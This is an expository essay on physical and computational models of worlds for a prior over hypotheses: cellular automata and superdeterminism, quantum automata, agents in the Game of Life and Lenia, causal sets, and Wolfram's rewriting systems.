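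Updating every cell simultaneously causes a separate problem, because it defines a universal "now" and a state of absolute rest, neither of which exists in special relativity. In *Quantum Electrodynamics from Quantum Cellular Automata*, Brun and Mlodinow (2025) show that for automata whose cells hold quantum states, relativity's symmetry returns at wavelengths much longer than a cell. They say that current technology could not detect the difference if a cell were about a Planck length across. The rest frame would then be hard to observe but not strictly unobservable, because sufficiently short waves would reveal it.

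### Bell's theorem and 't Hooft's automaton

The hardest experiment for a deterministic automaton to reproduce is one on pairs of photons, which the physicist John Bell analysed in the 1960s. An atom emits two photons in opposite directions. Alice measures one with a polarising filter at angle a or a′, and Bob measures the other at b or b′. Each result is +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't.

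Suppose every pair leaves the atom with definite answers A, A′, B and B′ to the four possible measurements, and consider

S = AB + A′B + AB′ − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so S is 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of cos 2(a − b) for the product AB. With a = 22.5°, a′ = −22.5°, b = 0° and b′ = 45°, the predicted average of S is 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have come close to this value.

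The derivation assumes that the filter settings are statistically independent of whatever the photons carry. Without this independence, the pairs measured at one setting might differ systematically from those measured at another. Superdeterminism drops this assumption. If the whole world is a cellular automaton, Alice and Bob are also patterns of cells, and the initial state of the grid determines both the settings they choose and what the photons carry.

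Gerard 't Hooft (2014) proposes in *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* that the world is always in one definite "ontological" state, which a deterministic law turns into another. He treats superpositions as tools for calculation. If the law is reversible, it permutes the states, and a permutation is a unitary operation, so the law can be described in the language of quantum mechanics. On this account, Schrödinger's cat is always either dead or alive, and no extra process of collapse is necessary.

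To see what the photons would need, 't Hooft calculates a distribution for their shared polarisation c that reproduces the quantum result:

W(c | a, b) = ½ |sin(4c − 2a − 2b)|

If Alice's filter is at 22.5° and Bob's is at 0°, no polarisation is more common among the photon pairs than 33.75°. If Alice turns her filter to 67.5°, pairs with that polarisation never occur. This correlation must hold even if Alice chooses her angle long after the photons have left the atom, by counting a mouse's droppings or measuring flickers in the light of a distant quasar.

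't Hooft argues that distant things can be correlated without any signal between them, as densities are in a fluid near its critical point. The quasars and the atom share a past in the early universe. Averaging over any one of a, b and c removes the correlation, which would explain why nobody notices it elsewhere. Alice also couldn't have chosen differently with everything else unchanged, since another choice requires another past. 't Hooft argues that a law preserves the correlation, because ontological states always evolve into ontological states. But he chose W to match the quantum prediction and did not derive it from a rule for cells. He also calls the photons' information about future settings a problem.

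The main objection to superdeterminism is that it requires a conspiracy. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, interpret the independence assumption as the claim that random sampling gives representative samples, which much of science relies on. Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, recount Tim Maudlin's comparison with a tobacco lobbyist who, faced with randomised trials on animals, insists that the random draw happened to put the cancer-prone animals in the smoking group. Defenders reply that the correlations belong only to the deepest variables of physics and are too fragile to affect a clinical trial. Cafiero and colleagues object that many defenders simply assume that a fundamental theory with this property exists, but credit 't Hooft with trying to construct one.

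*Superdeterministic hidden-variables models II* (2020) gives a mathematical version of the objection. It considers experimenters who can choose among several devices for setting the filters, and proves that the hidden variables must be fine-tuned for the results to depend on the settings but not on which device produced them. The proof assumes that other distributions of the hidden variables are possible in principle. A believer in a law like 't Hooft's could deny this, but a second argument in the paper doesn't need that assumption.

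For a prior over worlds, the dispute is about description length. If the initial grid has to list correlations between every future mouse and every future photon, the hypothesis is too long to be a serious candidate, but it would be a strong one, however odd it seemed, if a short rule and a simple grid produced those correlations. Nobody has found such a rule. 't Hooft has no automaton for the Standard Model, and *The Dirac Equation, Mass and Arithmetic by Permutations of Automaton States* (2025), which continues his programme, acknowledges that no model of this type yet produces quantum fluctuations deterministically. Waegell and McQueen call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific, which seems fair.

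### Cells that hold quantum states

A quantum cellular automaton keeps the grid and the uniform local rule, but each cell holds a quantum system, such as a qubit, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. At each step the same unitary operation acts on every block of neighbouring cells. *Reversible quantum cellular automata* proves that block steps like those of Toffoli and Margolus can build every automaton of this kind. Cells can be entangled, so the photons' measurement results don't have to be predetermined, and Bell's limit doesn't apply even if the measurement settings are fully independent.

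These automata have moved closer to known physics. *Non-abelian quantum cellular automata* (Bakircioglu and Arrighi, 2026) constructs the first one for a non-abelian gauge theory, the type of theory that describes the nuclear forces. In a gauge theory, the laws stay the same when we relabel the particles' internal states differently at every point, and "non-abelian" means that the order of the relabellings matters. The particles in this automaton have two "colours" and hop along a line. Hopping alone would break the symmetry, because neighbouring sites may use different labels, so a field on each link translates between them. One time step swaps left-moving and right-moving particles, makes them hop, applies an operation that gives them mass, and then updates the link fields. Every step is exactly unitary and respects the symmetry, whatever the size of the cells.

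As the cells and time steps shrink together, a first-order expansion gives the equations of the continuous theory. Bakircioglu and Arrighi leave the proof of convergence for future work. Their model has only one spatial dimension, and each link has infinitely many possible states, which a cellular automaton in the strict sense does not allow. Simply cutting off the higher states loses some probability.

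Brun and Mlodinow work in three dimensions and recover the equations for electrons and light, but without interaction between them. Adding a strictly local interaction tends to set off a cascade of particles with negative energy. In a one-dimensional model, they could make this negligible by letting the interaction span more cells. Grids can also produce spurious extra species of particle, which *Fermion Doubling in Dirac Quantum Walks* (2026) eliminates for single particles by adjusting one parameter. Quantum automata are therefore the more credible way to model physics on a grid. But the history they generate is a sequence of superpositions, and whether it describes one world or many depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

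### When two automata are the same world

In one cellular automaton, each cell in a line has two possible states, and its next state is the sum of its left and right neighbours modulo 2. Grouping the cells into pairs gives a line of larger cells with four possible states: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11.

| Step | Single cells | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | A B A A |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | A C C A |
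| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 | B A B A |

The pairs also form a cellular automaton. A pair (p, q) becomes (l + q, p + r) modulo 2, where l is the right-hand member of the pair to its left and r is the left-hand member of the pair to its right. The original rule table has eight entries of one bit each, and the new one has 64 entries of two bits each. A prior that halved the probability for every bit of the table would favour the original by 2¹²⁰ to 1, although the two describe the same events. A program prior is less extreme, since a short instruction can regroup the cells, but it still counts the two descriptions separately.

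Mathematicians call such automata conjugate. In the definition that Kari and Jalonen use, automata F and G are conjugate if there is a one-to-one translation H from all the grids of F onto all the grids of G, such that

H(F(c)) = G(H(c))

for every grid c. Translating and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then translating. H must also be continuous, which here means that each translated cell depends on only finitely many original cells. The automata are strongly conjugate if H also preserves shifts, so that moving the original grid by one cell moves the translated grid by one cell.

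The two automata in the table are conjugate but not strongly conjugate. In the original, only two grids look the same after any shift, all 0s and all 1s. The version with pairs has four such grids, so no translation that preserves shifts can match them up. Strong conjugacy is therefore too strict a test of sameness, because it treats the choice of unit cell as part of the world. Plain conjugacy seems too loose. If we extend it to grids of different dimensions, any renumbering of the cells counts as a translation between worlds where no cell ever changes. A frozen line is then conjugate to a frozen three-dimensional grid, despite their different numbers of dimensions. A reasonable compromise would let us regroup cells into equal blocks and then require strong conjugacy.

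Kari and Jalonen prove that neither of the two standard definitions can be checked by a general method: no algorithm can decide whether two one-dimensional automata are conjugate, or whether they are strongly conjugate. The same holds for reversible automata in two dimensions. Entropy measures how fast the number of different histories that a patch of cells can show grows with time, and conjugate automata always have the same entropy. No algorithm can always tell the two cases apart even when we are guaranteed that the automata are either strongly conjugate with zero entropy, or not conjugate because the first has more entropy than the second. We can therefore merge the duplicates we recognise when constructing a prior, but no computer program can find them all.

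## Cellular automata as worlds that contain agents

Cellular automata are useful to theorists of embedded reasoning even if our physics is not a cellular automaton. An agent in an automaton is a pattern of cells that follow the same local rule as all the others. It has no tape or port that brings in data from outside. To work out what the agent observes, a theorist must first identify which cells make it up and how neighbouring cells can change them. Automata are simple enough for people to try out answers to Soares's question of what it means for a world to contain a reasoner.

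### Cai, from one tile to many

Bensinger's imaginary reasoner Cai experiences colours in groups of four.

| Moment | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Cai believes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid of white, grey and black tiles, and that each colour it sees comes from one of the four tiles next to it. On one hypothesis, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The northern tile must then have turned black at moment 3, and the law of the grid needs special exceptions to allow this. On another hypothesis, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes, but a grey tile looks cyan when it is to the north. The second hypothesis has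 a simpler law but a more complicated bridge rule. Both fit all sixteen colours but predict different colours later.

In both hypotheses, Cai is a tile with three possible states, far too few to hold the reasoning that produced them. Cai's thinking must therefore happen off the grid, and its four neighbours in effect only supply it with observations, even though Cai appears on the grid. Neither hypothesis implies that Cai's thoughts would change if the central tile turned white.

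Bensinger then enlarges Cai to a block of tiles, with finer patterns inside them that do the computing. A tile on the left is its sensor, one on the right is its motor, and other parts hold its beliefs and its goal, which is to have as many grey tiles as possible. Cai can now consider hypotheses that it could not state before:

- An anvil lands on the block, and Cai has no more experiences of any kind.
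- A change to the sensor makes Cai perceive its surroundings as smells instead of colours.
- Damage to the tiles that hold its goal makes Cai stop wanting grey tiles.

The enlarged Cai also has a reason to protect its sensor, because without one it could not respond to the grid and would produce fewer grey tiles. The one-tile Cai would avoid anvils only if its designers had anticipated them.

One of the programs in Solomonoff induction simulates the larger grid, including the anvil, and prints the colours at the sensor. After the anvil lands, the program must either print some colour or print nothing and stop contributing to the forecast. The physics of the grid doesn't determine which colour to print, because the sensor no longer exists.

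Bensinger left open the problem of writing an algorithm that forms the richer kind of hypothesis. Such an algorithm would also have to work with incomplete maps, because Cai's memory has fewer tiles than the grid it describes.

### Steering a large grid from one corner

Cai's grid is only a diagram. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asks what an agent could do in an automaton that people can run. In Flint's example, someone chooses the contents of a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells in the top-left corner of a Life grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. The other cells are filled at random, and the person cannot see them. Flint's "control question" is whether the person can choose a pattern for the square that makes the whole grid resemble a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

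The face can only be approximate, because some Life grids can't arise from any other grid. Also, for any given filling of the surroundings, your 2^(10⁴⁰) options can lead to at most 2^(10⁴⁰) of the 2^(10⁶⁰) possible grids. No choice can succeed for every filling, either. In a reply to the post, Richard Kennaway imagined surroundings that are empty except for a copy of your square, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. Life's rule preserves that symmetry, so the grid can never become a smiley face, which doesn't have it. Flint therefore changed the question to require success for at least 99% of fillings.

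Conway's Game of Life might be able to contain agents because it can support computers, and so perhaps an artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them. But structures in Life are fragile. Flint gives the example of a computer that adds whole numbers and would fail if almost any one of its live cells died. A machine in Life can move only by rebuilding itself in a new place, and it would have to do this while thinking and being hit by gliders. The machine would get no warning of the gliders, because they travel as fast as any signal can cross empty space.

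Oscar Cunningham, another reader, expected the random region to settle quickly into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that stay still or oscillate. Rival agents are unlikely to form there by chance. A particular pattern of n cells should appear about A/2ⁿ times in a random area of A cells, so we can expect to find it only if n is below log₂ A. For Flint's grid, that limit is about 199 cells, roughly a 14-by-14 square, which is much too small for an agent.

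The main obstacle is then clearing the ash. Cunningham fired gliders into it along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more than it created, but the debris piled up into a "stalagmite of ash". A second reader got the same result. A cleaning machine might also remove a pattern that has been absorbing a stream of gliders, which would release the stream. About a year after the post, Dave Greene reported that Life enthusiasts had made significant progress. They had no proven method, but Greene thought a very slow machine might succeed more than 99% of the time.

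Paul Christiano pointed out that Life, unlike our physics, is not reversible, a difference that matters more than the engineering. Under a reversible rule, different initial surroundings must lead to different final grids. Nearly 10⁶⁰ random bits would then have to survive in a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, which leaves almost no room for a picture. An agent in such a world can impose order only if its surroundings are already orderly or if it can move the disorder elsewhere. We would therefore learn little about control in a world like ours from success in Life. Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible automaton, as a closer model.

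Flint also proposes an "AI hypothesis", that any pattern able to impose a chosen simple shape on a much larger region must do so by perception, thought and action. Readers made a good case against it in the replies. One called itaibn0 argued that a single fixed routine might clear all the ash, because ash looks much the same everywhere. Running the routine might take very little intelligence, even though designing it could take a great deal. Vanessa Kosoy added that the designer knows Life's rule and the statistics of the surroundings in advance, whereas an AI should be able to learn such things for itself.

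Flint's other proposal, to define AI by influence, holds up better. Intelligence is usually defined by how well a system's actions respond to its observations, but a pattern of cells has no fixed set of actions or observations. Influence can be defined without them, as how much the starting state of a small region affects the later state of a large one. The definition is broad, though. When Richard Ngo objected that plants and microbes also start small and reshape their surroundings, Flint agreed, and grouped trees and bacteria with humans and future AIs, separately from rocks and armchairs.

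### What a glider can survive

A glider is simple enough to analyze completely. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) applies the ideas of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as systems that keep producing the parts that produce them. In their terms, the cognitive domain of such a system is the set of interactions it can undergo without losing its identity.

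Beer counts the dead cells that touch a glider's live cells as part of the glider, because the glider would break up if they were alive. Another 24 cells surround this larger pattern, and there are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible arrangements of live and dead cells among them. A glider alternates between two shapes, a "wedge" and a "rocket". Beer placed each shape in every arrangement, with the rest of the grid empty, and calculated the next step. The wedge breaks up in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. The cases in which the glider survives fall into six classes.

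| Shape | Arrangements | What the glider does |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | Carries on as in empty space |
| Wedge | 21,112 | Keeps its direction but skips a stage of its cycle |
| Wedge | 8,192 | Reverses, entering the return cycle at one of its rocket stages |
| Wedge | 34,816 | Reverses, entering the return cycle at the other rocket stage |
| Rocket | 15,456 | Carries on as in empty space |
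| Rocket | 7,040 | Turns through a right angle |

For a glider in a given starting state, all the arrangements in one row of the table lead to the same next state, so the glider itself keeps no trace of which one it met. In this limited sense, the table lists everything a glider can "know" about its immediate surroundings. Beer derived the table from Life's rule without first giving the glider any sensors. The cells that matter change from row to row, so the glider has no fixed sense organ.

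Beer also let the surroundings evolve naturally after the first step. A wedge survives for one step in 72,440 arrangements, but for two steps in only 4,458 of these and for more than ten in only 2,241. Two gliders that meet in an otherwise empty grid can't turn each other, because a glider changes course only when there are live cells in at least two separate places around it, and another glider touches it in only one. A later paper, *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019), works out every possible "glider life" in sufficiently small Life universes.

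### Searching for sturdier agents

Lenia is a continuous relative of Life. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) uses a version in which each cell of a 256-by-256 grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the rule takes a weighted sum over a cell's neighbourhood, converts it into an amount of growth or decay, and adds that to the cell's value. Small changes to the rule cause small changes in the next grid, so a computer can improve the rule gradually, which is impossible in Life because its cells are either alive or dead.

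*Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to search for patterns that form a body, hold it together and navigate around obstacles. Fixed obstacles occupy one layer of the grid, and the patterns form in another. A pattern detects an obstacle only through damage to its own body. The search program repeatedly chooses a target position slightly beyond those that earlier patterns reached. It then adjusts both the rule and the starting pattern so that a compact blob will arrive there, with obstacles scattered at random over half of the grid.

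To count as a "sensorimotor agent", a pattern had to stay in one piece for longer than a training run, travel a minimum distance and survive at least 95% of its encounters with random obstacle fields. Hamon and colleagues compared their method with random search, giving each method ten runs and the same number of simulations.

| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and starting patterns produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
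| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Of these, robust to obstacles | 261 | 20 |

The computing budgets were equal, so the fair comparison is 261 to 20, or about thirteen to one. Nine of the ten guided runs found at least one agent. The best agents also coped with conditions absent from their training, such as changes of scale and collisions with other agents, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

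These results show that a uniform local rule can support bodies much sturdier than a glider's, with no central unit making decisions. They don't show how common such bodies are in a typical world, because the program changed the laws of each world until an agent appeared. Navigating obstacles also falls far short of having beliefs about a grid, as Cai does.

### Noise, continuity and quantum states

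Beer's method depends on an exact rule and a finite list of surroundings. With noise, a glider would have only some probability of surviving each arrangement, but that probability could still be calculated. Agents can also survive some noise. Hamon and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that their best patterns survived when cells updated at random times rather than all at once. The patterns also tolerated considerable random errors in the cells' values, but disintegrated when the errors exceeded a certain level.

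Continuity is harder to handle, because a Lenia pattern has infinitely many possible surroundings and Hamon and colleagues could only test a sample. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) derive a glider's limits of survival without testing every case. They start from a network of 352 small processes, each of which creates, destroys or preserves the state of one cell, and trace which processes make which others possible. They say it is not yet clear how to do this in Lenia, where the processes form a continuum. Conservation laws seem less of an obstacle, since Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) built a version of Lenia that conserves mass in *Flow-Lenia*.

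In a quantum automaton, the cells around an agent can be in a superposition of arrangements. The law is linear, so the result is a superposition of what each arrangement would have produced. If one arrangement turns the agent and another destroys it, the result includes both a living agent and a dead one. Beer's table has no row for this outcome. Whether such a world contains an agent depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

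### Who decides what counts as an agent

Even in Life, the rule and the grid determine only which cells are alive. Enthusiasts have built devices that turn a glider round, but in every case Beer examined, the device destroys the glider and produces another a few steps later. An observer could describe the same sequence of cells as one glider turning or as one glider dying and another being born. Beer and colleagues count a glider as dead after any disruption of its organisation. They acknowledge that their result is "partially observer dependent", because the limits of survival would change if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as a survivor.

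The number of states a glider can be in also depends on convention. There are 16 for each cell of the grid if absolute position matters, and 16 in total if only shape, orientation and handedness do. Beer argues that there are only two from the glider's own point of view, wedge and rocket, because a glider cannot detect which way it faces. The six classes in the table then reduce to four, because only an outside observer can distinguish reversing from continuing.

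Hamon and colleagues' preprint on Lenia calls all 486 stable moving patterns "moving agents", while the published paper calls them "moving stable solitons" and reserves "agent" for the robust ones. The published paper also cites a proposal by Biehl and Virgo that an agent is a system together with an interpretation of it as pursuing a goal under uncertainty. This definition makes explicit that the interpretation comes from outside the system, but it requires some limit on interpretations, because a sufficiently contrived one could make a rock count as an agent.

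Such a criterion partly serves as a bridge rule, and a prior over worlds has to include it. Rischel favours a whole-world prior conditioned on the world containing observers. If Hamon's 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern were the candidate worlds, and moving agents were the observers, 486 would qualify under the preprint's use of "agent" and 261 under the published version's.

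## Causal graphs and causal sets

A causal graph is a set of events with arrows showing which events each one depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. Unlike a cellular automaton, it doesn't assign events positions on a grid or times on a global clock. One event comes before another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second, so some pairs of events have no order in time.

Suppose a computer works out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5). It can do the two additions in either order.

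| Step | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: 2 + 3 = 5 | b: 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 2 | b: 4 + 5 = 9 | a: 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 3 | c: 5 × 9 = 45 | c: 5 × 9 = 45 |

The two runs have different step-by-step records of the machine's memory but the same causal graph, a → c ← b, because in both runs c depends on a and b, and neither addition depends on the other. Ten independent additions could be done in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same graph. These orders count as millions of different worlds under a prior over step-by-step records, but as one world under a prior over causal graphs.

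### Computations without a clock

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Gács and Levin proposed that this graph is the computation. In their paper *Causal Nets or What Is a Deterministic Computation?*, a causal net is a graph with labelled arrows that represents the whole space-time history of a computation, whatever device carries it out. They impose two conditions. Determinism requires that if two parts of the net are isomorphic, so are their immediate consequences. Locality requires that events that jointly cause another event be connected to each other by arrows. The arithmetic example violates locality because nothing connects the two additions. To satisfy the condition, we would have to include whatever brings the two sums together inside the machine.

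A program here is a list of the small patterns in which an event may follow from its causes. Together with a starting net, it generates exactly one causal net. A Turing machine fits this definition if each event is a tape cell at a given time, with arrows from the neighbouring cells one step earlier and from the same cell two steps earlier. Gács and Levin point out that the amount of memory in use "at one moment" then depends on how we assign times to the events, so it has no unique value. They compare this to the lack of a universal "now" in relativity.

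The events in a causal net have no numbers or names, which limits what a net can compute. For example, Gács and Levin conclude that no program can determine whether a ring of n identical nodes has an odd or even number of nodes if n has a large prime factor. A Turing machine would start at the first cell and count, but a ring has no first node. Every node has the same surroundings and so does the same thing. Any merging of nodes therefore has to divide the ring into small groups of equal size, which is impossible if n is a large prime. A program that works on strings can always start from the first bit, but the world it describes may have no such starting point.

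The cells of an automaton don't have to update together either. In *Deterministic Computations Whose History Is Independent of the Order of Asynchronous Updating*, Gács (1995) studies networks that have the same history whatever order their sites update in, whether one or many at a time.

### Geometry from order and number

In 1987 the physicists Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed that spacetime itself is a structure of this type, which they called a causal set. According to Surya (2019), in *The causal set approach to quantum gravity*, it is a set of elements with a relation ≺, read as "precedes", that meets three conditions:

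- if x ≺ y and y ≺ z, then x ≺ z;
- two different elements never precede each other;
- only finitely many elements lie between any two.

The last condition is called local finiteness. The number of elements in a region represents the region's spacetime volume, which combines its size in space with its duration.

We can turn the causal graph of a computation into a causal set by letting x ≺ y whenever a chain of arrows leads from x to y. If a → b → c, adding an arrow from a to c changes the graph but not the order, so different causal graphs can give the same causal set.

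Two theorems from the 1970s suggest that so sparse an object could describe spacetime. They concern the relation that holds between two events when something slower than light could travel from the first to the second. Wüthrich and Huggett (2020), in *Spacetime from causality*, state both. Suppose we can pair the points of two spacetimes one-to-one so that this relation holds in one exactly when it holds in the other. Stephen Hawking, A. R. King and P. J. McCarthy proved that if the pairing is also continuous in both directions, the two geometries agree except for scale. In symbols,

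g′ = Ω² g

where g and g′ are the metrics, which fix lengths and durations, and Ω is a scale factor that can vary from point to point. David Malament then showed that continuity follows automatically if both spacetimes are "distinguishing", meaning that no two points have the same future and no two have the same past. One half of this condition without the other isn't enough.

Both theorems assume a consistent direction of time throughout each spacetime. Surya adds that spacetime must have more than two dimensions. With only one dimension of space, we could independently and unevenly stretch the two directions in which light travels, even with kinks, without changing the order of any events.

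In four dimensions the metric has ten components at each point. The causal order fixes nine of them, and volume can supply the tenth. Doubling every length leaves the order unchanged but multiplies four-dimensional volumes by 2⁴, or 16. Counting points doesn't reveal this change in continuous spacetime, where every region has infinitely many, but it does in a causal set, where the enlarged region has 16 times as many elements.

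The theorems do not cover every spacetime that general relativity allows. Some solutions contain loops in time, and all the events on such a loop have the same past and future, so causal order doesn't distinguish them. The philosopher John Earman raised this objection in 1972 to the idea that causal order underlies all spacetime structure. Wüthrich and Huggett reply that causal set theory is a rival to general relativity and doesn't have to reproduce all of it, but they count the exclusion of loops as a drawback. It is also a drawback for an ideal reasoner, because a prior over causal sets gives probability zero to any world with a loop in its basic order, and Bensinger wanted reasoners to allow for the possibility of time travel.

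### Scattering points instead of laying a grid

A regular grid can't keep number proportional to volume for every observer. Surya gives an example in which a region contains seven grid points, but a region of the same shape and volume contains none once we redraw the grid as a moving observer would see it. Causal set theorists therefore scatter the elements at random, a procedure called Poisson sprinkling. If the density is ρ, the chance of finding n elements in a region of volume v is

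P(n) = (ρv)ⁿ e^(−ρv) / n!

All observers agree on volumes in spacetime, so this formula gives the same result for all of them, however they are moving. Causal sets therefore have no state of absolute rest, unlike cellular automata.

Surya cites a calculation that random scattering has a probability of about 10²⁵² × e^(−10⁷²), effectively zero, of leaving even one gap the size of an atomic nucleus anywhere in a region as large as our present universe. An element sprinkled into infinite flat spacetime almost certainly has infinitely many nearest neighbours, spread along the paths that light could take, whereas a cell in Conway's Game of Life has eight. Causal sets therefore lack the simple locality that makes automata easy to work with.

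### Whether a causal set fixes its spacetime

The theorems of the 1970s are about continuous spacetimes. For causal sets, theorists need the *Hauptvermutung* (main conjecture), the conjecture that one causal set cannot be a good sprinkling of two spacetimes that differ on a large scale. If it is false, a causal set is an ambiguous description of a world.

Whether the conjecture is true depends on how we make it precise. The mathematician Olaf Müller (2025), in *On the Hauptvermutung of Causal Set Theory*, proves it for infinite sequences of points whose counts converge to the volumes. For a finite number of points, he shows it is false if we compare spacetimes by the durations between their events. This is because we can enormously stretch a thin tube of spacetime inside a region so small that it probably contains none of the points. The finite version is true if the points are spread evenly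 enough and we compare the volumes of pasts and futures instead of durations.

Braun (2025), in *Spacetime reconstruction by order and number*, takes random samples from two spacetimes of equal finite volume. He proves that, under some conditions on their causal structure, the spacetimes are identical exactly when samples of every size have the same statistics of order. Madsen (2026), in *On the Uniqueness of Embeddings of Causal Sets*, comes closest to the physical case by proving that a single finite causal set, sprinkled densely enough, can't fit two noticeably different spacetimes. He gives an explicit error that shrinks to zero as the density grows. His proof also requires the longest chain between two elements to track the time between them, a condition that dense sprinklings almost always satisfy.

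Some months later, *A Generating Polynomial for Convex Subsets of Posets* (2026) still called the conjecture open, and its exact wording isn't agreed. Madsen's result is nevertheless close to what a prior over worlds needs, because it means that a well-behaved causal set describes only one large-scale spacetime. But a vast number of causal sets can describe the same smooth spacetime, which Surya compares to a glass of water whose molecules can be arranged in many ways. A prior over causal sets therefore counts each smooth spacetime many times.

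### Growth without a preferred order

Most causal sets do not resemble any spacetime. Almost every causal set with a large number n of elements consists of three layers, with about n/4 elements at the bottom, n/2 in the middle and n/4 at the top. A prior that gave all causal sets of a given large size equal probability would therefore make it almost certain that the world lasts for only three moments.

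Rideout and Sorkin (2000), in *A Classical Sequential Growth Dynamics for Causal Sets*, derive better probabilities from a growth process in which elements come into existence one at a time, and none appears in the past of an existing element. The only real time is the relation ≺, and the order in which elements appear is only a device for calculation, so they require the probability of reaching a given causal set to be the same for every such order. They call this "discrete general covariance", after the principle in relativity that coordinates have no physical meaning.

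In their simplest model, each new element has an independent probability p of being linked to each existing one. It comes after the elements it is linked to and everything that precedes them. Let q = 1 − p. There are three ways to grow a world in which one element precedes a second, while a third, the "loner", is unrelated to both.

| Order of birth | Chance for the second birth | Chance for the third birth | Product |
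|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, later, loner | p | q² | pq² |
| Earlier, loner, later | q | pq | pq² |
| Loner, earlier, later | q | pq | pq² |

The products are equal, as required. The world's total probability is their sum, 3pq², so a world with more possible birth orders gets more weight. Rideout and Sorkin mention that one could treat the elements as indistinguishable, which would merge the last two rows and apparently lead to a richer set of laws.

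They add one more condition, "Bell causality", by which the relative chances of two possible births depend only on the elements in the past of either. Assuming also that no possible birth has probability zero, they find that each stage of growth has only one free number, the chance qₙ that the next element is unrelated to all n existing ones. In the simple model, qₙ = qⁿ.

This is one of the few priors that apply directly to worlds, without a universal machine or program lengths, although someone still has to choose the numbers qₙ. It is incomplete as physics. The simple model produces universes that repeatedly expand and collapse back to a single element. Bell causality also resembles the assumption behind Bell's limit on photon experiments. Rideout and Sorkin therefore acknowledge that a classical random law would have to give up Bell causality to reproduce quantum effects. They intended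 the model as a step towards a quantum theory of growth. In 2019 Surya wrote that causal set theory still had no satisfactory quantum law derived from first principles.

### Wolfram's rewriting systems

Stephen Wolfram, who turned from automata to rewriting systems, starts with a deterministic rule and tries to obtain spacetime from its causal graph. In 2020, Wolfram, in *Finally We May Have a Path to the Fundamental Theory of Physics*, illustrated the method with four relations between abstract elements:

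{1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {2,4}

We can draw these as a graph with four arrows. In general a relation may join more than two elements, and the structure is then a hypergraph. Wolfram's example of a rule is

{x,y}, {x,z} → {x,z}, {x,w}, {y,w}, {z,w}

It says to find any two relations with the same first element and replace them with four, where w is a new element. Applied to {2,3} and {2,4}, with 5 as the new element, it gives

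{1,2}, {3,4}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,5}, {4,5}

The rule can now act on {2,4} and {2,5}, or on {3,4} and {3,5}. Each pair includes a relation that the first event created, so the causal graph has an arrow from the first event to each of these two possible events. It has no arrow between them, since neither uses a relation that the other creates. Wolfram hopes that after an enormous number of events the hypergraph will look like space and the causal graph will look like spacetime.

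The rule doesn't specify which event happens first. *Axiomatic Quantum Field Theory in Discrete Spacetime via Multiway Causal Structure* (2023) defines a rule as causally invariant if every order of updating produces isomorphic causal graphs. One of Wolfram's examples is a rule on strings of letters that replaces BA with AB. Here are two ways of applying it to BBAA.

| After event | One order | Another order |
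|---|---|---|
| 0 | BBAA | BBAA |
| 1 | BABA | BABA |
| 2 | ABBA | BAAB |
| 3 | ABAB | ABAB |
| 4 | AABB | AABB |

In both columns, the first swap makes two others possible and the last swap depends on both, so the causal graph is a diamond. BBBAAA takes nine swaps, which can happen in 42 different orders, and every order gives the same causal graph, a three-by-three grid.

Other rules lack this property. If AA becomes B, then AAAA can turn into BB in two events, or into ABA in one event, after which nothing more can happen. *Pregeometric Spaces from Wolfram Model Rewriting Systems as Homotopy Types* (2021) notes that a rule can lack the property even if all histories reach the same final state. Suppose A can become B or C, and C can become B. Every history that starts from A ends in B, but some take one event and others two. With rules like these, a world hypothesis has to specify an order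 of events or include all the orders.

Wolfram connects causal invariance with relativity because different orders of updating resemble the different ways moving observers divide spacetime into moments. He also says his models reproduce Einstein's equations for gravity, assuming that the updates are random enough for averages to work and that the distances in question are large compared with one connection but small compared with the whole network. He concedes that the derivation is not yet rigorous.

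### The physicists' objections

Physicists reacted mostly negatively. Scientific American's *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram’s ‘Theory of Everything’*, published soon after the launch, quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the approach an "infinitely flexible philosophy" onto which one could graft any known physics. Daniel Harlow of MIT pointed out that experiments confirm existing theories with a precision of up to one part in 10 billion, while Wolfram's successes were "at best, qualitative". Others objected that Wolfram had announced a breakthrough in hundreds of pages without first submitting shorter papers to peer review.

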